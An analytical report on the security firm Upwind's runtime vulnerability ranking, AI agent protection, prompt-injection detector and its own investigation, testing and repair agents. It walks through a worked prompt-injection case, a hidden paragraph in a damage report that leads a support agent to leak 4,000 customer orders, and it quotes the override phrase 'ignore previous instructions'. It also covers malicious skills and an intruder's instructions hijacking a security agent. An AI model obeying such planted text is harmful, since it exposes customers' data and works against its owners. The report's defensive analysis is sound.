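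Watching for a full month before trusting the list would have prevented this mistake, but a program that runs once a year would need to be watched for a year. No waiting period is long enough for code that runs only when someone does something unusual, such as uploading a picture in an obsolete format. Runtime data show only what a program has done so far in ordinary use, so they can miss the unusual uses that attackers look for.

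The other filters can mislead as well. An attacker who has already broken into the catalogue can still reach a warehouse program with no internet connection. A workload without customer data can be a good place to start a longer attack. Upwind's *Vulnerability Management* page says the product ranks vulnerabilities by "real attack paths", which should catch some of these cases if the map is accurate.

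The length of the final list is a poor measure of the filter, since picking twelve of the 1,000 vulnerabilities at random would also shorten the list by 98.8%. If 15 of the 1,000 would really let an attacker do damage and ten of those are among the final twelve, most of the twelve deserve attention, but a third of the real dangers are among the other 988. The engineers should therefore work through the twelve and then keep going down the list. Cohen's suggestion of removing unused packages from the software is better still, since an attacker can't exploit a library that has been removed.

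### Loaded code and executed code

A program may load a large library but use only a small part of it. *The Revolution in Cloud Security Prioritization* (Michelucci, March 2026) describes a stricter test that Upwind had added, which checks whether a live workload executes the exact function that contains the flaw. A large language model extracts the names of the flawed functions from each vulnerability's public description. The sensor then attaches to those functions in running programs, without changes to the customer's code, and reports when one of them executes.

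The language model is useful because most public descriptions of vulnerabilities do not list the affected functions in a form that software can read, as Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) found in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*. If the model picks the wrong function, though, the sensor will monitor that function instead and report that nothing has happened. Michelucci gives no error rate for this step.

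Seeing a flawed function run is strong evidence that the flaw matters, as Michelucci argues. But a flaw can also matter when its function has not yet run, and Michelucci concedes that "a code path may be reachable without ever being exercised". In the tea shop, the faulty function might be the one that handles damaged invoices, which would not run until somebody sent one.

Whether vulnerable code runs can also depend on a program's settings. *SCARVA* (2026) gives the example of MongoDB, a database that contains a vulnerable copy of the compression library Brotli. An analysis of the code alone would find that MongoDB can reach the flaw, but the database never selects Brotli under its default settings. Runtime data would correctly give the flaw a low priority until an administrator changes the setting.

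Datadog, the monitoring company that tried to buy Upwind, has a similar ranking feature. Its *Runtime Prioritization Engine* also combines runtime behaviour with exposure and the availability of an exploit.

### Raising an alert and finding the code

The same records serve when an attack is under way. Upwind generates a timeline that explains how the incident began and how far it has spread, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloud security startup Upwind raises $250M funding round* (2026), and identifies the attacker's tactics. For the tea shop, the timeline might start with an odd request to the payment program at 3:09, followed by the shell at 3:10, a read of the customer database at 3:12 and an upload to the unknown address at 3:13. Without the sensor, the engineers would have to piece this together from several logs in the morning. Customers can also set up playbooks, which are scripts that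 carry out part of the response automatically. (Upwind sells AI agents for investigation and repair too.)

A playbook could shut down the container, but Kubernetes would soon start another with the same flaw, because the flaw is in the package it uses to make every copy. Someone has to fix the source code. Upwind says it links a finding to the developer and the commit (a saved set of changes to the code) that introduced it. Data from the customer's release system make this possible because they can show which package a container came from and which version of the code went into that package. Upwind can then send the task to Jira or Slack, where developers already track their work.

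Upwind also checks new code before its customers release it, SiliconANGLE reported. It looks for flaws in application updates and in the scripts companies use to manage cloud settings, and shows which data an insecure update would put at risk. New code has no runtime data until it runs, so at this stage Upwind has to work much as other scanners do.

### Sensors and agentless scanning compared

| | Agentless scanning | Sensors |
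|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every account and disk that the roles allow | Only machines with a working sensor |
| Speed | As recent as the last scan or query | Close to immediate |
| Effort | A set of permissions for the whole organisation | Installation and updates on every cluster or virtual machine |
| Blind spots | Which code runs, and events between scans | Risky settings, unsupported systems, machines nobody told the security team about |
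| Load on the customer's programs | Little or none | Some, and more for programs that handle many files |

Coverage is the best argument for agentless scanning. A virtual machine that a developer started for an experiment and forgot will have no sensor on it, and it may well be the first machine an attacker finds. A scanner with the right role will still find it, along with its old software and open ports.

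Sensors are much faster than snapshot scans. The tool in *eBPF-PATROL* took 23 microseconds on average to intercept a system call and decide whether to allow it. A snapshot scan can't stop an attack in progress, and Houssel and colleagues point out that an attacker can carry out critical steps between two snapshots and leave no evidence in either.

Sensors leave gaps even when a customer wants them everywhere. The tea shop can't put one underneath its photograph tool, which runs as a serverless function, because the cloud provider controls the kernel. In 2024, customers with Linux kernels below version 5 had to use a different build of the sensor, according to Upwind's *Connect an AWS account with CloudFormation* guide. Some companies also isolate risky containers with gVisor, which handles most of a container's system calls itself, so few reach the machine's kernel. Upwind built support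 for gVisor so that one customer, Spacelift, could see the processes inside such containers.

A cautious customer could scan everything from outside in the first week and then install sensors where a break-in would do the most damage. The tea shop would put them on its payment program and probably on the machine that runs its AI agent.

### Where the claim of 95% fewer alerts comes from

On its vulnerability page, Upwind tells customers to "focus on the 5% of vulnerabilities that pose real risk". The earliest version of this claim appears to be in Cohen's September 2023 launch post, which promised to cut noise from vulnerability alerts by more than 90%. Neither page explains how Upwind arrived at its number.

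The 95% figure has a clearer source, Upwind's case study of the advertising company Anzu. Anzu's security team cut its vulnerability alerts by more than 95% in its first hour with the product. This shows how much the filters removed, but an hour is a very short time to learn what a company's software does, and anything that runs nightly or monthly would have looked unused.

Other case studies use similar numbers for different things. Upwind reportedly eliminated 95% of *non-critical* alerts at the legal software company EvenUp, which would leave all the critical alerts and 5% of the others. At People.ai, false positives fell by 20% to 30%. The EvenUp case study's headline claim is that problems were fixed seven times faster. Upwind's vulnerability page now promises the same multiple to customers in general, possibly based on EvenUp's experience alone.

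Data from Sysdig, a rival, suggest that the size of the reduction is at least realistic. Hernández (2023), in *Vulnerability Prioritization*, reported that only 15% of serious vulnerabilities with an available fix were in packages in use at runtime. But that figure comes from Sysdig's own customers, and because Sysdig also sells runtime security, it has the same interest as Upwind in reporting a low number.

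Academic researchers have tested a related method, which analyses a program's code to check whether it calls the vulnerable function. Zhou and colleagues ran two popular scanners on 16 open-source projects in four programming languages. The scanners reported 113 vulnerabilities, but the researchers could confirm only nine when they read the code by hand. Ten of one project's alerts concerned a large Ruby library. Almost all of them were about web attacks, and the project never used the flawed parts of the library.

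Checking for calls to the vulnerable functions cut the 113 alerts to 42 and kept all nine confirmed vulnerabilities. That is encouraging, but nine is a small number to test a filter on, and 33 of the remaining 42 alerts were false. In a separate automated test on 12 projects in the Go language, the same approach cut 121 alerts to 31, a 74% reduction. The researchers warn that their method does not handle programs that load code while they run, where a sensor should do better.

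*SCARVA* cites a higher figure for another tool, VulTracer, which removed 94% of the false positives from npm audit, a scanner for JavaScript packages. That figure isn't directly comparable to Upwind's 95%, which is a share of all alerts. If 60 of 100 alerts are false, removing 94% of the false ones leaves about 44 alerts. Removing 95% of all alerts leaves five, which means discarding at least 35 of the 40 real ones.

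These studies support the idea that most alerts from an ordinary scanner concern code that a program doesn't use, but they analysed source code rather than running programs. To test Upwind's ranking in the same way, researchers would have to examine the vulnerabilities it moved to the bottom of a customer's list and count how many an attacker could have used.

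## How Upwind protects companies' AI applications and agents

The tea shop's break-in stands out in runtime data because a payment program doesn't normally start a command shell. An AI agent's behavior is harder to judge because the agent doesn't follow a fixed list of steps.

An agent may also reach a database through an account that other software already uses. In the 2026 post that launched its AI security platform, Upwind describes agents that call APIs under the same account as a company's scheduled jobs. Suppose the tea shop's agent shares an account with the program that reads every order to write the nightly stock report. If the agent reads every order one evening, the database's log will look the same as when the report program runs.

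A model on its own only produces text. The surrounding software gives it a list of tools, such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund", and runs the ones it selects. Many companies connect these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside data and software. Upwind's *Stop Prompt Injection at Runtime* describes three ways companies give agents too much: tools the job doesn't need, access to more data than it requires, and freedom to take steps that a person should approve.

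An attacker can use all of this without breaking into anything, by putting instructions into text that the model will read. This is called prompt injection. Security researcher Bruce Schneier and his coauthors explain in Lawfare that a language model takes in its owners' commands, a user's email and a retrieved document as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Nothing in the design separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, so the model may follow a sentence in a customer's attachment as if the shop's owners had written it. Developers can't fix this by patching a single line of code, because the weakness is in the design itself.

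Skills also bring in outside instructions. A skill is a downloadable package of directions that a company can add to its agent for a particular task. Upwind gives the example of an engineer who installs a skill for analysing logs. In one setup step, the agent downloads a helper program from a website and runs it with the engineer's access. From then on, the website's owner controls what the program does.

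Companies may not even know which agents they have. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that one large American company had approved 300 AI agents and found 18,000 active on its employees' devices in August. This is probably an extreme case, because the number comes from the security company CrowdStrike, whose president used it to introduce a product for finding agents. It also weakens the claim on Upwind's homepage that endpoint security products "cannot differentiate humans from agents", since CrowdStrike's endpoint product could at least find the agents. Deciding whether a person or an agent took a particular action is harder, though.

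### From a poisoned document to the orders database

Suppose a customer tells the tea shop that a teapot arrived broken and attaches the courier's damage report. The customer has added a paragraph to the report with instructions for any AI assistant to collect last month's orders and include them in its reply. A person would probably overlook that paragraph.

The agent's software extracts the report's text and sends it to the model, along with the owners' instructions and the customer's message. The model responds with a tool request for all of last month's orders. The software runs the request under the agent's account, the database returns 4,000 names and addresses, and the agent begins its reply.

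No program has started a shell or contacted an unknown address. What the owners could learn depends on what they monitor:

| Monitored | What the owners would see | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Settings and permissions | The agent's account can read every order | The attack itself |
| System events | The agent's software connects to the model and the database, as it does all day | What the connections carried |
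| Database requests | A request for 4,000 orders from an agent that usually asks for one | Why the agent made it |
| Prompts and model outputs | The added paragraph, then the model's tool request | Which account ran the request and what else it can reach |

Upwind gives a similar example, in which an attack starts with a crafted chat message and also ends with an unwanted database request. Each step seems legitimate by itself, so Upwind's detection product looks for the sequence: a suspicious prompt, a tool call that the agent doesn't normally make, a request to data it rarely touches, and a connection to an unfamiliar network address. The tea shop attack wouldn't include the last step, because the stolen addresses leave in an ordinary reply to a customer.

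Upwind also claims in that post that scans of an AI system's settings "miss this entirely", which is too strong. A scan could have shown the owners beforehand that a support agent had access to every order. Upwind itself blames that kind of access for turning a manipulated model into a real loss. If the database had limited the agent to the orders of the customer it was talking to, the attacker would have gained nothing from the added paragraph.

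Schneier and his coauthors recommend this kind of limit. They divide such attacks into seven steps, starting with prompt injection, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026). They advise assuming that the first step will succeed and stopping the attack later, partly by restricting what an agent may do.

### What Upwind sells now and what it plans

In December 2025 Upwind announced a set of AI products built on its existing platform. Ashur and Hassan (2025), in *Introducing Upwind’s Unified AI Protection, Built for Modern Cloud Environments*, write that Upwind had extended its eBPF-based network monitoring to decode AI traffic and detect sensitive data in prompts. Another part traces an agent's work from the first prompt through its tool calls to the files and cloud systems it changes. Upwind has since added more:

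| Product | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | Lists models, agents, tools and the accounts they use | Announced December 2025; Upwind is rebuilding the graph |
| Agent tracing | Connects prompts to tool calls and their effects | Announced December 2025 |
| AI Sensor for Endpoints | Records prompts and AI tools in use on Mac and Windows computers | First version June 2026; more features planned |
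| AI Agent Context Scanner | Checks agents' instructions, tools and skills | Announced July 2026 |
| AI DR (detection and response) | Flags unusual agent behaviour and reconstructs attacks | General release July 2026 |

The inventory is the simplest of these. According to The Next Web's *Upwind, the next-gen wiz, now secures every corner of the AI stack*, a customer can look up which model each agent uses, whether it has guardrails (filters on what goes in and out), when somebody last used it, and which account it runs under. The inventory also marks databases that feed AI systems and contain personal data or passwords. For the tea shop, one entry could show that the support agent has no guardrails and uses the stock report's account. The owners could correct both before an attack.

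Upwind had already announced early versions of the endpoint sensors, scanners and inventory graph that Shachar listed as plans in October. By November, Upwind's homepage advertised "a unified graph of your cloud & AI inventory," so the October plans were probably for further work on existing products.

Much work may remain on Upwind's endpoint sensor. *Announcing Upwind AI Sensor for Endpoints* (Shachar, 2026) lists blocking threats and governing the use of AI in browsers among the things customers can do with it. But the post later describes three features as still "in the works": blocking or censoring a prompt before it goes through, browser-level monitoring, and a record of each agent's normal behaviour. The first version was probably best at discovery and recording, so a customer who wants to stop an employee from pasting a client list into a chatbot should ask to see that feature working.

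Upwind released its context scanner on 30 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Upwind adds context scanning for AI agents* (2026). The scanner collects AI agents' instructions from laptops, cloud workloads and outside AI services, then searches those instructions for hidden commands, leaked passwords and unsafe downloads. Upwind says the scanner also runs suspicious components in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no harm.

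The sandbox matters because reading a skill's files is not enough to show that the skill is safe. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* describes a test in which a fake skill passed scanners that examined only its own files. The skill reportedly reached 26,000 agents, which it directed to instructions on an outside page. A sandbox could follow such a link, but the page's owner can change the page after the scan. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) also points out that certain commands in a skill for the coding agent Claude Code run before the model sees the skill, so training the model to refuse malicious instructions cannot stop them.

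The scanner would not have helped in the broken teapot example either, because the damage report arrived with the customer's message. AI DR is meant to catch such attacks by learning which tools and data each agent normally uses and flagging departures as they happen. Upwind says it can trace an attack back to the document or tool response that started it, show what data the agent touched, and suggest which session or credential to revoke. This helps after a theft, but if the agent sends its reply three seconds after the database request, all 4,000 addresses may be gone before the owners can act.

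### Can runtime data show what an agent is trying to do?

Upwind makes its largest claim for this technology in the October press release. It says that fragmented security tools produce alerts without enough context "to determine the intent behind an AI agent's activity", and that its own runtime data provide that context.

The agent might request the same 4,000 orders for two different reasons. In November, an owner asks it for last month's addresses so that the shop can post its Christmas catalogue. In December, the agent makes an identical request because of the paragraph in the damage report. The processes, files and connections could be the same in both cases, so only the text that went into the model would distinguish the two requests.

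Shachar seems to accept this. In June, The Next Web reported his argument that security companies spent years watching processes and network flows, while the important activity has moved to prompts, tool calls and the data they return. So Upwind's claim is plausible only if "runtime data" includes prompts and model outputs as well as system events. Its newer products collect both, but that creates problems that ordinary sensors don't have.

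Programs normally encrypt their connections to an AI provider, so a sensor that watched only the network would record scrambled data. The sensor has to capture the text on the customer's machine, before the program encrypts it. Ashur and Hassan name three formats of AI traffic that Upwind can decode but don't explain how it deals with encryption. As with the tea shop's photograph tool, the customer can't install a sensor under an agent that runs as a managed service, so Upwind would probably depend on whatever records the provider makes available.

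Checking messages for malicious instructions also reduces privacy, because the tea shop must let a security product read all of them. A customer writing about a late parcel might mention an illness or a divorce, and an employee might ask a chatbot about a pay dispute.

A complete transcript shows the instructions a model received and the action it requested, but it doesn't establish what the model was trying to do. If the model explains its choice, the explanation is more text from the same model and may not be accurate. Upwind's "agent intent tracking" is narrower than its name suggests. As Upwind describes it, the feature checks whether a user is trying to push the agent into something it shouldn't do, such as using a tool outside its job. The prompt is good evidence of the user's intent.

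Behaviour alone can be badly misleading. Sophos, another security company, examined the activity its endpoint product recorded from AI coding agents on Windows computers. These agents install software, operate browsers and keep trying different approaches when something fails. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports that some of this activity was indistinguishable from what an intruder might do, and some from normal use of the network. The finding is more credible because Sophos was describing a difficulty for its own product rather than complaining about a rival's.

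A record of normal behaviour helps, but relying on it can lead to false alarms and missed attacks. The tea shop's Christmas mailing would set off an alarm because the agent had never requested so many orders. A patient attacker could stay close to the usual pattern for months by asking for one extra address in each conversation.

For many decisions, though, the owners don't need to know the intent. They could let the model read only a customer's own orders during a conversation with that customer, and have a person approve anything larger. This rule would stop the December request whatever the model was trying to do, and would delay the catalogue by a few minutes.

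### How often the detector would be wrong

Upwind built its detector for malicious prompts with the chipmaker Nvidia. Fixed rules, such as blocking the phrase "ignore previous instructions", fail when an attacker rewords the request, so the detector works in three stages:

1. A small classifier picks out the traffic that is going to a language model.
2. An Nvidia model turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A second classifier has learned which regions of these numbers tend to contain attacks.
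3. A larger language model examines the uncertain cases and must choose from a fixed set of categories.

The first stage keeps costs down because most of a company's traffic never reaches a model. The second stage should recognise reworded attacks that a rule would miss.

TechIntelPro, a technology news site repeating Upwind's announcement, reports an accuracy of 99.88% for the first stage and 94.53% for the second. But Upwind calls the 99.88% "precision", which is the share of a detector's alerts that are real, whereas accuracy is the share of all requests it classifies correctly.

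The difference is large when attacks are rare. Suppose a big retailer's agent receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are attacks, and the second stage correctly classifies 94.53% of both attacks and harmless messages. It would catch about 95 attacks and miss five. It would also flag 5.47% of the 99,900 harmless messages, or about 5,460, so only about one alert in sixty would be a real attack.

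If 94.53% is the precision instead, about one alert in eighteen was false in Upwind's test. That is much better, but precision depends on what share of the test messages were attacks. The imaginary detector above would also have a precision of 94.53% on a test set that was half attacks and half harmless messages, and it would still overwhelm the retailer with false alarms. Precision also doesn't count the attacks a detector missed.

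Upwind has two answers to this problem. The third stage can clear some of the false alarms, and AI DR is supposed to alert on a suspicious sequence, not on a suspicious prompt alone. Suppose 2% of the falsely flagged messages come before an unusual tool call, while 80% of the detected attacks do. The retailer would then get about 109 false alarms and 76 real ones each day, which a security team could work through, but it would miss 24 of the 100 attacks instead of five. These numbers are invented, but any product that combines signals faces the same tradeoff. Upwind gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate in its announcement of AI DR's general release.

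Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 5.47% chance of getting past the detector and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries twenty times has about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Nineteen alerts from one customer ought to get that customer blocked, but a careful attacker would spread the attempts across several accounts.

Eli Edelkind, a security executive at Upwind customer CAVA, says on Upwind's *Cloud & AI Security Platform* page that his team takes every alert seriously "because there are no false positives". He was probably speaking of Upwind's alerts in general. A detector of malicious language that never raised a false alarm would almost certainly miss many attacks.

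### Aegis and the research lab

A lab that Upwind has built around the startup Aegis now does some of the work of improving this detection. Omri Limor and Saar Ankonina founded Aegis at the start of 2026, according to Globes' *Upwind acquires Israeli AI security startup Aegis* (2026). They had served together in cyberattack roles in Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, and later worked at the security companies Sweet Security and Centra. Aegis operated in secret and developed technology for recognising attacks that involve AI agents.

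Upwind and Aegis worked together for several months before Upwind offered to buy the company. Aegis was raising money from investors at the time and had previously raised only several million dollars, as far as Globes could establish. Aegis's founders told their social media followers that they were starting work at Upwind about a month before the acquisition was officially announced on 23 September.

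Upwind did not disclose the price it paid for Aegis. Market sources told Globes they estimated it at about $30 million, paid in Upwind shares. Beinsure's *Unicorn Upwind acquires Aegis and launches AI Labs for Cybersecurity* (2026) also describes a share deal, worth "tens of millions", which is consistent with the estimate but too vague to confirm it. At a $3.8 billion valuation, $30 million of shares is about 0.8% of Upwind. If the deal used January's $1.5 billion valuation, Aegis's founders and investors received about 2%, and October's round more than doubled the value of their shares.

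Aegis reportedly had no customers or revenue, so Upwind was paying for a small team and less than a year's work. The partnership had at least let Upwind's engineers try the technology first. Paying in shares saved cash and gave the founders a reason to stay, although nobody has reported whether they must stay for a set period to keep the shares.

Limor and Ankonina now lead the lab. In September it had 12 developers and researchers from both companies, and Upwind planned to have 25 within three months. Globes calls it Upwind AI Security Labs, while Upwind used the name AI Labs for Cybersecurity in October. The lab's researchers look for new attack techniques and ways to detect them. Pogorelec lists four research areas: AI security, the security of agents, advanced AI systems, and a combined programme on frontier models, systems and benchmarks. A public benchmark with realistic numbers of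 harmless messages would let customers compare Upwind's detector with others.

Other security companies have been buying similar expertise. Cato Networks acquired Aim Security, Palo Alto Networks acquired Protect AI, and Cyera acquired Oasis Security. Shachar told Globes that he plans to acquire more AI products, and the lab may grow beyond 25 people if he does.

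## The AI agents Upwind sells to investigate, test and repair

Upwind also sells its own AI agents, which do part of a security team's work. Blue investigates alerts, Red tests whether an attacker could use a weakness, and Green prepares repairs. (In security exercises, a red team attacks and a blue team defends.) A fourth agent, Choppy, answers questions in plain language and passes work to the other three. Upwind launched them in May 2026 as its Agentic Pack. In October, according to Pogorelec, Upwind said customers were already using Blue, Red and Green.

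In his launch post for Upwind, Shachar says the company spent 18 months on the project. He compares the agents to self-driving cars and expects them, given enough context, to eventually "act more accurately than any human". Among competitors, Wiz sells a Red Agent and a Green Agent, and Microsoft has a system with agents in all three colours. Upwind claims an advantage from the runtime data its agents use.

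No outside test of Upwind's agents seems to have been published. Researchers have tested other AI agents on all three jobs. Their results don't measure Upwind's product, but they give some idea of the mistakes to expect.

### Blue and the investigation of alerts

Blue starts from what Upwind calls a Threat Story, a group of related detections. Michelucci (2026), in *Introducing the Upwind Blue Agent*, describes an investigation in roughly these steps:

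1. Blue collects the story's events and forms a first hypothesis.
2. It checks network addresses, domains and files against databases of known threats.
3. A coordinating process called the Case Manager works out which questions are still open and sends them to specialist investigators for cloud, process and network data.
4. Blue gives a verdict of true positive, false positive or inconclusive, with a confidence level and a numbered list of evidence.

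An analyst can then ask Blue follow-up questions or open the records behind a claim. In a later post, *Upwind Blue Agent*, Michelucci (2026) argues that one model reading all the records together would be harder to control and its conclusions harder to explain. The post's example starts with an intruder's command shell on a database server, continues with a download and changed files, reaches a second server and ends with a search of the network, a sequence that no single log contains in full.

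The option of an inconclusive verdict is a good sign, because evidence is often missing. Upwind's *Agentic Security* page is less carefully worded and promises a "definitive verdict". Blue uses runtime data from the previous seven days. If an intruder entered the tea shop's payment program on 1 December and waited until the 12th to steal anything, Blue could describe the theft well but miss how the intruder got in.

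Upwind checks Blue on test cases with known answers, partly by having a language model grade its reports, but it has not published the scores. The closest published test is of an agent that Amazon Web Services (AWS) built for the same job. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) contains 794 test cases based on 129 patterns from AWS incident records. The researchers set up realistic cloud environments and carried out either attacks or harmless activity that looked like an attack.

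The agent recognised 97.1% of the 475 attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the 319 false alarms. According to the researchers, experienced analysts typically recognise 85% to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms, but those ranges come from operational records, not the same cases. Amazon also evaluated its own agent. The 73.4% may be too high. The paper gives a total of 85 false alarms that the agent took for attacks, but its results for the four types of case add up to about 100, which would lower the rate to 69%.

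Even so, an agent like this could save a lot of work. Suppose a company gets 1,000 alerts a month and 20 are real attacks. At the headline rates, the agent would pass on about 19 attacks and 260 false alarms, leaving analysts with about 280 alerts to read. It would also dismiss a real attack about once every two months. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many attacks the analysts missed when they had all 1,000 alerts to review.

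Amazon's agent did worst on cases where someone appeared to have run a malicious file. It dismissed fewer than half of the false alarms in this category, and in the real attacks it found only 18% of the evidence beyond the alert itself. The agent relied on CloudTrail, a log of requests to Amazon's cloud that doesn't show which processes ran or which files changed inside a machine. Upwind's sensors record this activity, so the result supports the company's argument that an AI investigator needs runtime data. The researchers plan to add such data but haven't tested how much it helps.

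*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 135 alerts and on 25 incidents taken from training sites for junior analysts. Models from 2025 such as GPT-5 did much better than older ones but still left "a lot of room for improvement". The researchers had to rewrite many of the training questions because they revealed too much. Asking which address carried out the port scan, for example, tells the model that a port scan took place. An alert can likewise mislead an investigator by implying what happened, so Blue's first hypothesis could steer the rest of its work.

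### Red and the testing of weaknesses

Red looks for routes an attacker could take through a customer's systems. It combines information about vulnerabilities, wrong settings, exposed APIs and permissions with Upwind's runtime data, and reports which routes seem usable and why. In the tea shop, one route might run from the internet through the old library in the payment program to the program's cloud account, which can delete the shop's backups.

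Harel, Saban and colleagues write in *Building Autonomous Cloud & AI Security* that Red uses Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from Nvidia, for its reasoning. The model helps choose which weaknesses to investigate further. Upwind's posts about Blue and Green don't name the models those agents use.

Upwind is less clear about how far Red goes in attacking a customer's systems. The *Agentic Security* page says that Red "safely tests" an environment and probes weaknesses in the live system. Upwind's *Validate Real Cloud Risk with Red, the Validation Agent* mostly describes analysis of how weaknesses connect. Attempting a real attack would reveal obstacles that analysis can overlook, such as a login page, but it could also crash a program that customers are using. Upwind does not explain what makes the tests safe or whether a person approves them.

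One kind of test starts automatically when Red discovers an AI agent. Red runs part of garak, Nvidia's open-source tool for attacking AI systems, to try prompt injection and unsafe tool use. The tea shop's support agent can issue refunds, so a successful attack during the test might send somebody real money. The owners should find out beforehand whether Red can test a copy of the agent with a fake refund tool.

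An attack that works on a test copy of an application may not work on the live system. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), AI agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications. For each one, they demonstrated a working attack on a local copy of the application that they had set up. Many of the reports were still false alarms, partly because some attacks worked only under the conditions of the copy. Red's access to live systems should help it avoid reporting such attacks.

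*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a trial on a live university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine real vulnerabilities and ranked above nine of the ten professionals. About 82% of its reports were valid. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. Existing agents did worse than most of the professionals, and AI agents raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with graphical interfaces. A live trial is better evidence than the contest puzzles used in many other tests, where an agent only has to find a hidden piece of text. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) argues that such puzzles only weakly reflect real work.

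The *Agentic Security* page also says Red can prove which risks "your team can stop worrying about". Proving that a risk can be ignored is much harder than proving that it is real. Red can show that the payment program has a weakness by breaking in, but if it fails, the owners know only that it didn't find a way in with the methods it tried, and a patient attacker may try others.

### Green and the repair of many findings at once

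Green traces findings from across Upwind's product to the code, settings or permissions that caused them. It then writes a plan and prepares a change. Upwind's examples include updating a software library, narrowing an account's permissions and closing a public endpoint. Green can deliver a change as a pull request, a proposed code edit that developers review before accepting.

Green saves the most work when many findings share a cause. If a company builds 40 container packages on the same base package, and the base contains 25 vulnerabilities, a scanner will report 1,000 findings. One update to the base could clear them all, but a bad update could break all 40 packages. A security director at the software company Litera says on Upwind's page that Green finds "the one fix that affects hundreds of assets" and saves days of work.

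*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a repair that stops a crash can still leave the flaw exploitable or break the program's normal behaviour. The researchers gave 11 AI agents 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, each with an input that crashed the program. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of cases, but its pass rate fell to 81.7% when the researchers tried related inputs that exploited the same flaw. Only 59.2% of its repairs passed those tests and also preserved the program's normal behaviour.

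One failure came from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a program passes 15 or more values to a function, mruby should pack them into a list. A counting mistake in the compiler sometimes left them unpacked, and the part of mruby that runs the program then read the wrong memory and crashed. The AI agent stopped that crash by adding a check where it occurred, but the compiler still made the mistake, similar functions could still crash, and some programs would now silently use the wrong values.

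The researchers chose flaws whose cause was some distance from the crash, so agents should do better on ordinary ones. Spending up to five times as much on each repair barely helped. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), which used different tasks, only 24.8% of AI-written security patches were fully correct. Another 10.3% kept the program working but left it vulnerable, and these are especially dangerous because they seem fine.

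*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a patch which blocks the known attack but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That claim goes too far for an emergency, when blocking the attack criminals are using can give a team another day to find the cause. The warning is fair for routine work. If Green's update made 1,000 findings disappear without removing the flaw, nobody would have a reason to look again.

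Many of Green's repairs should be easier than fixing C code, because updating a library usually means choosing a version that somebody else has already repaired. Atlassian, which makes software for developers, found this kind of work well suited to AI agents because a ticket lists the safe version, a few types of fix cover most cases, and the project's tests can check the result. Atlassian still had an engineer decide whether to release the change.

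### The tea shop's alert, from investigation to repair

With all three agents, the response to the tea shop's break-in might go like this:

| Stage | What happens | Does a person approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Blue connects the events and gives a verdict of true positive | No, if automatic investigation is on (in beta in September) |
| Containment | Upwind's sensor stops the command shell | Yes, either at the time or by setting a policy in advance |
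| Testing | Red checks whether the same route leads to the backups | Upwind doesn't say |
| Planning | Green drafts an update to the library and removes the permission to delete backups | No |
| Repair | The shop accepts the changes and releases them | Yes |

Upwind says a person must approve "any write or execute action" by Green. Riley reported Upwind's claim that its agents can "carry out the fix", presumably after that approval.

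The sources differ on whether Blue contains threats itself. Klinghofer (2026) writes in *Move Faster From Cloud Risk to Remediation With Upwind Agentic Pack* that Blue "takes response actions", and Upwind's homepage describes "people and agents" containing a threat. Michelucci's two posts describe only investigation and leave the response to analysts. A customer should find out which is true before turning Blue on.

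Upwind could already stop attacks automatically in 2023, long before it had these agents. *Automate Threat Detection & Response for Kubernetes Workloads* (Cohen, 2023) describes a feature that let customers kill a malicious process without shutting down its container, or set a policy to kill the process every time it tried to run. A log recorded who used the feature and whether it worked. The customer chooses the rule, so an AI model doesn't have to judge each case.

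Upwind's posts don't list the permissions each agent needs. Blue can do much of its work with the read access customers already give Upwind. Green needs write access to a code repository to open pull requests there, and would need more than Upwind's read-only cloud roles to change a cloud setting directly.

The posts about Green don't describe an undo procedure either. Developers can normally reverse a code change by releasing the previous version again. That works well if a library update stops the payment program from starting, but it doesn't refund customers the new version has already charged twice.

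### Speed and the cost of a mistake

A security director at the internet company IAC says on Upwind's page that Blue has cut analysts' work "from hours to minutes". That is plausible, since people take a long time to collect records from several systems. But the tea shop's intruder was uploading customer data four minutes after the first odd request. Blue waits briefly before it starts investigating so that related events can accumulate, and the data might be stolen before it finished.

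A policy that kills the shell immediately would be faster, but it would act on less evidence. Suppose a false alarm costs the shop $2,000 in lost sales and a theft costs $100,000. If the policy always prevents the theft, it is worthwhile if more than about 2% of the alerts that trigger it are real. The threshold would be much higher for a hospital, where stopping the wrong program could delay treatment. The security software company Elastic warns customers that automatically cutting a machine off from the network can block "critical business processes". Datadog suggests that the security team choose which threats justify an automatic response and the engineers choose which systems can withstand one.

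Repairs are rarely so urgent. If the old library has been in the payment program for eight months, waiting until an engineer wakes up adds little risk unless attackers are already using the flaw. In that case, the shop can contain the problem first. Wiz's *Introducing the Green Agent* describes this approach. The tea shop could block the unknown address at once and review the new library in the morning.

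Broad permissions create a different danger, because Blue has to read text that attackers wrote. An intruder could put instructions for an AI in a file's name, just as the tea shop's customer hid instructions in the damage report. If Blue can only read, the worst it is likely to do is dismiss a real attack. If it can also revoke access, the intruder might get it to lock out the shop's owners. Begimher and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether Amazon's agent resists prompt injection. Upwind says Choppy carries evidence between the agents, so a planted instruction that Blue failed to catch might also reach Green.

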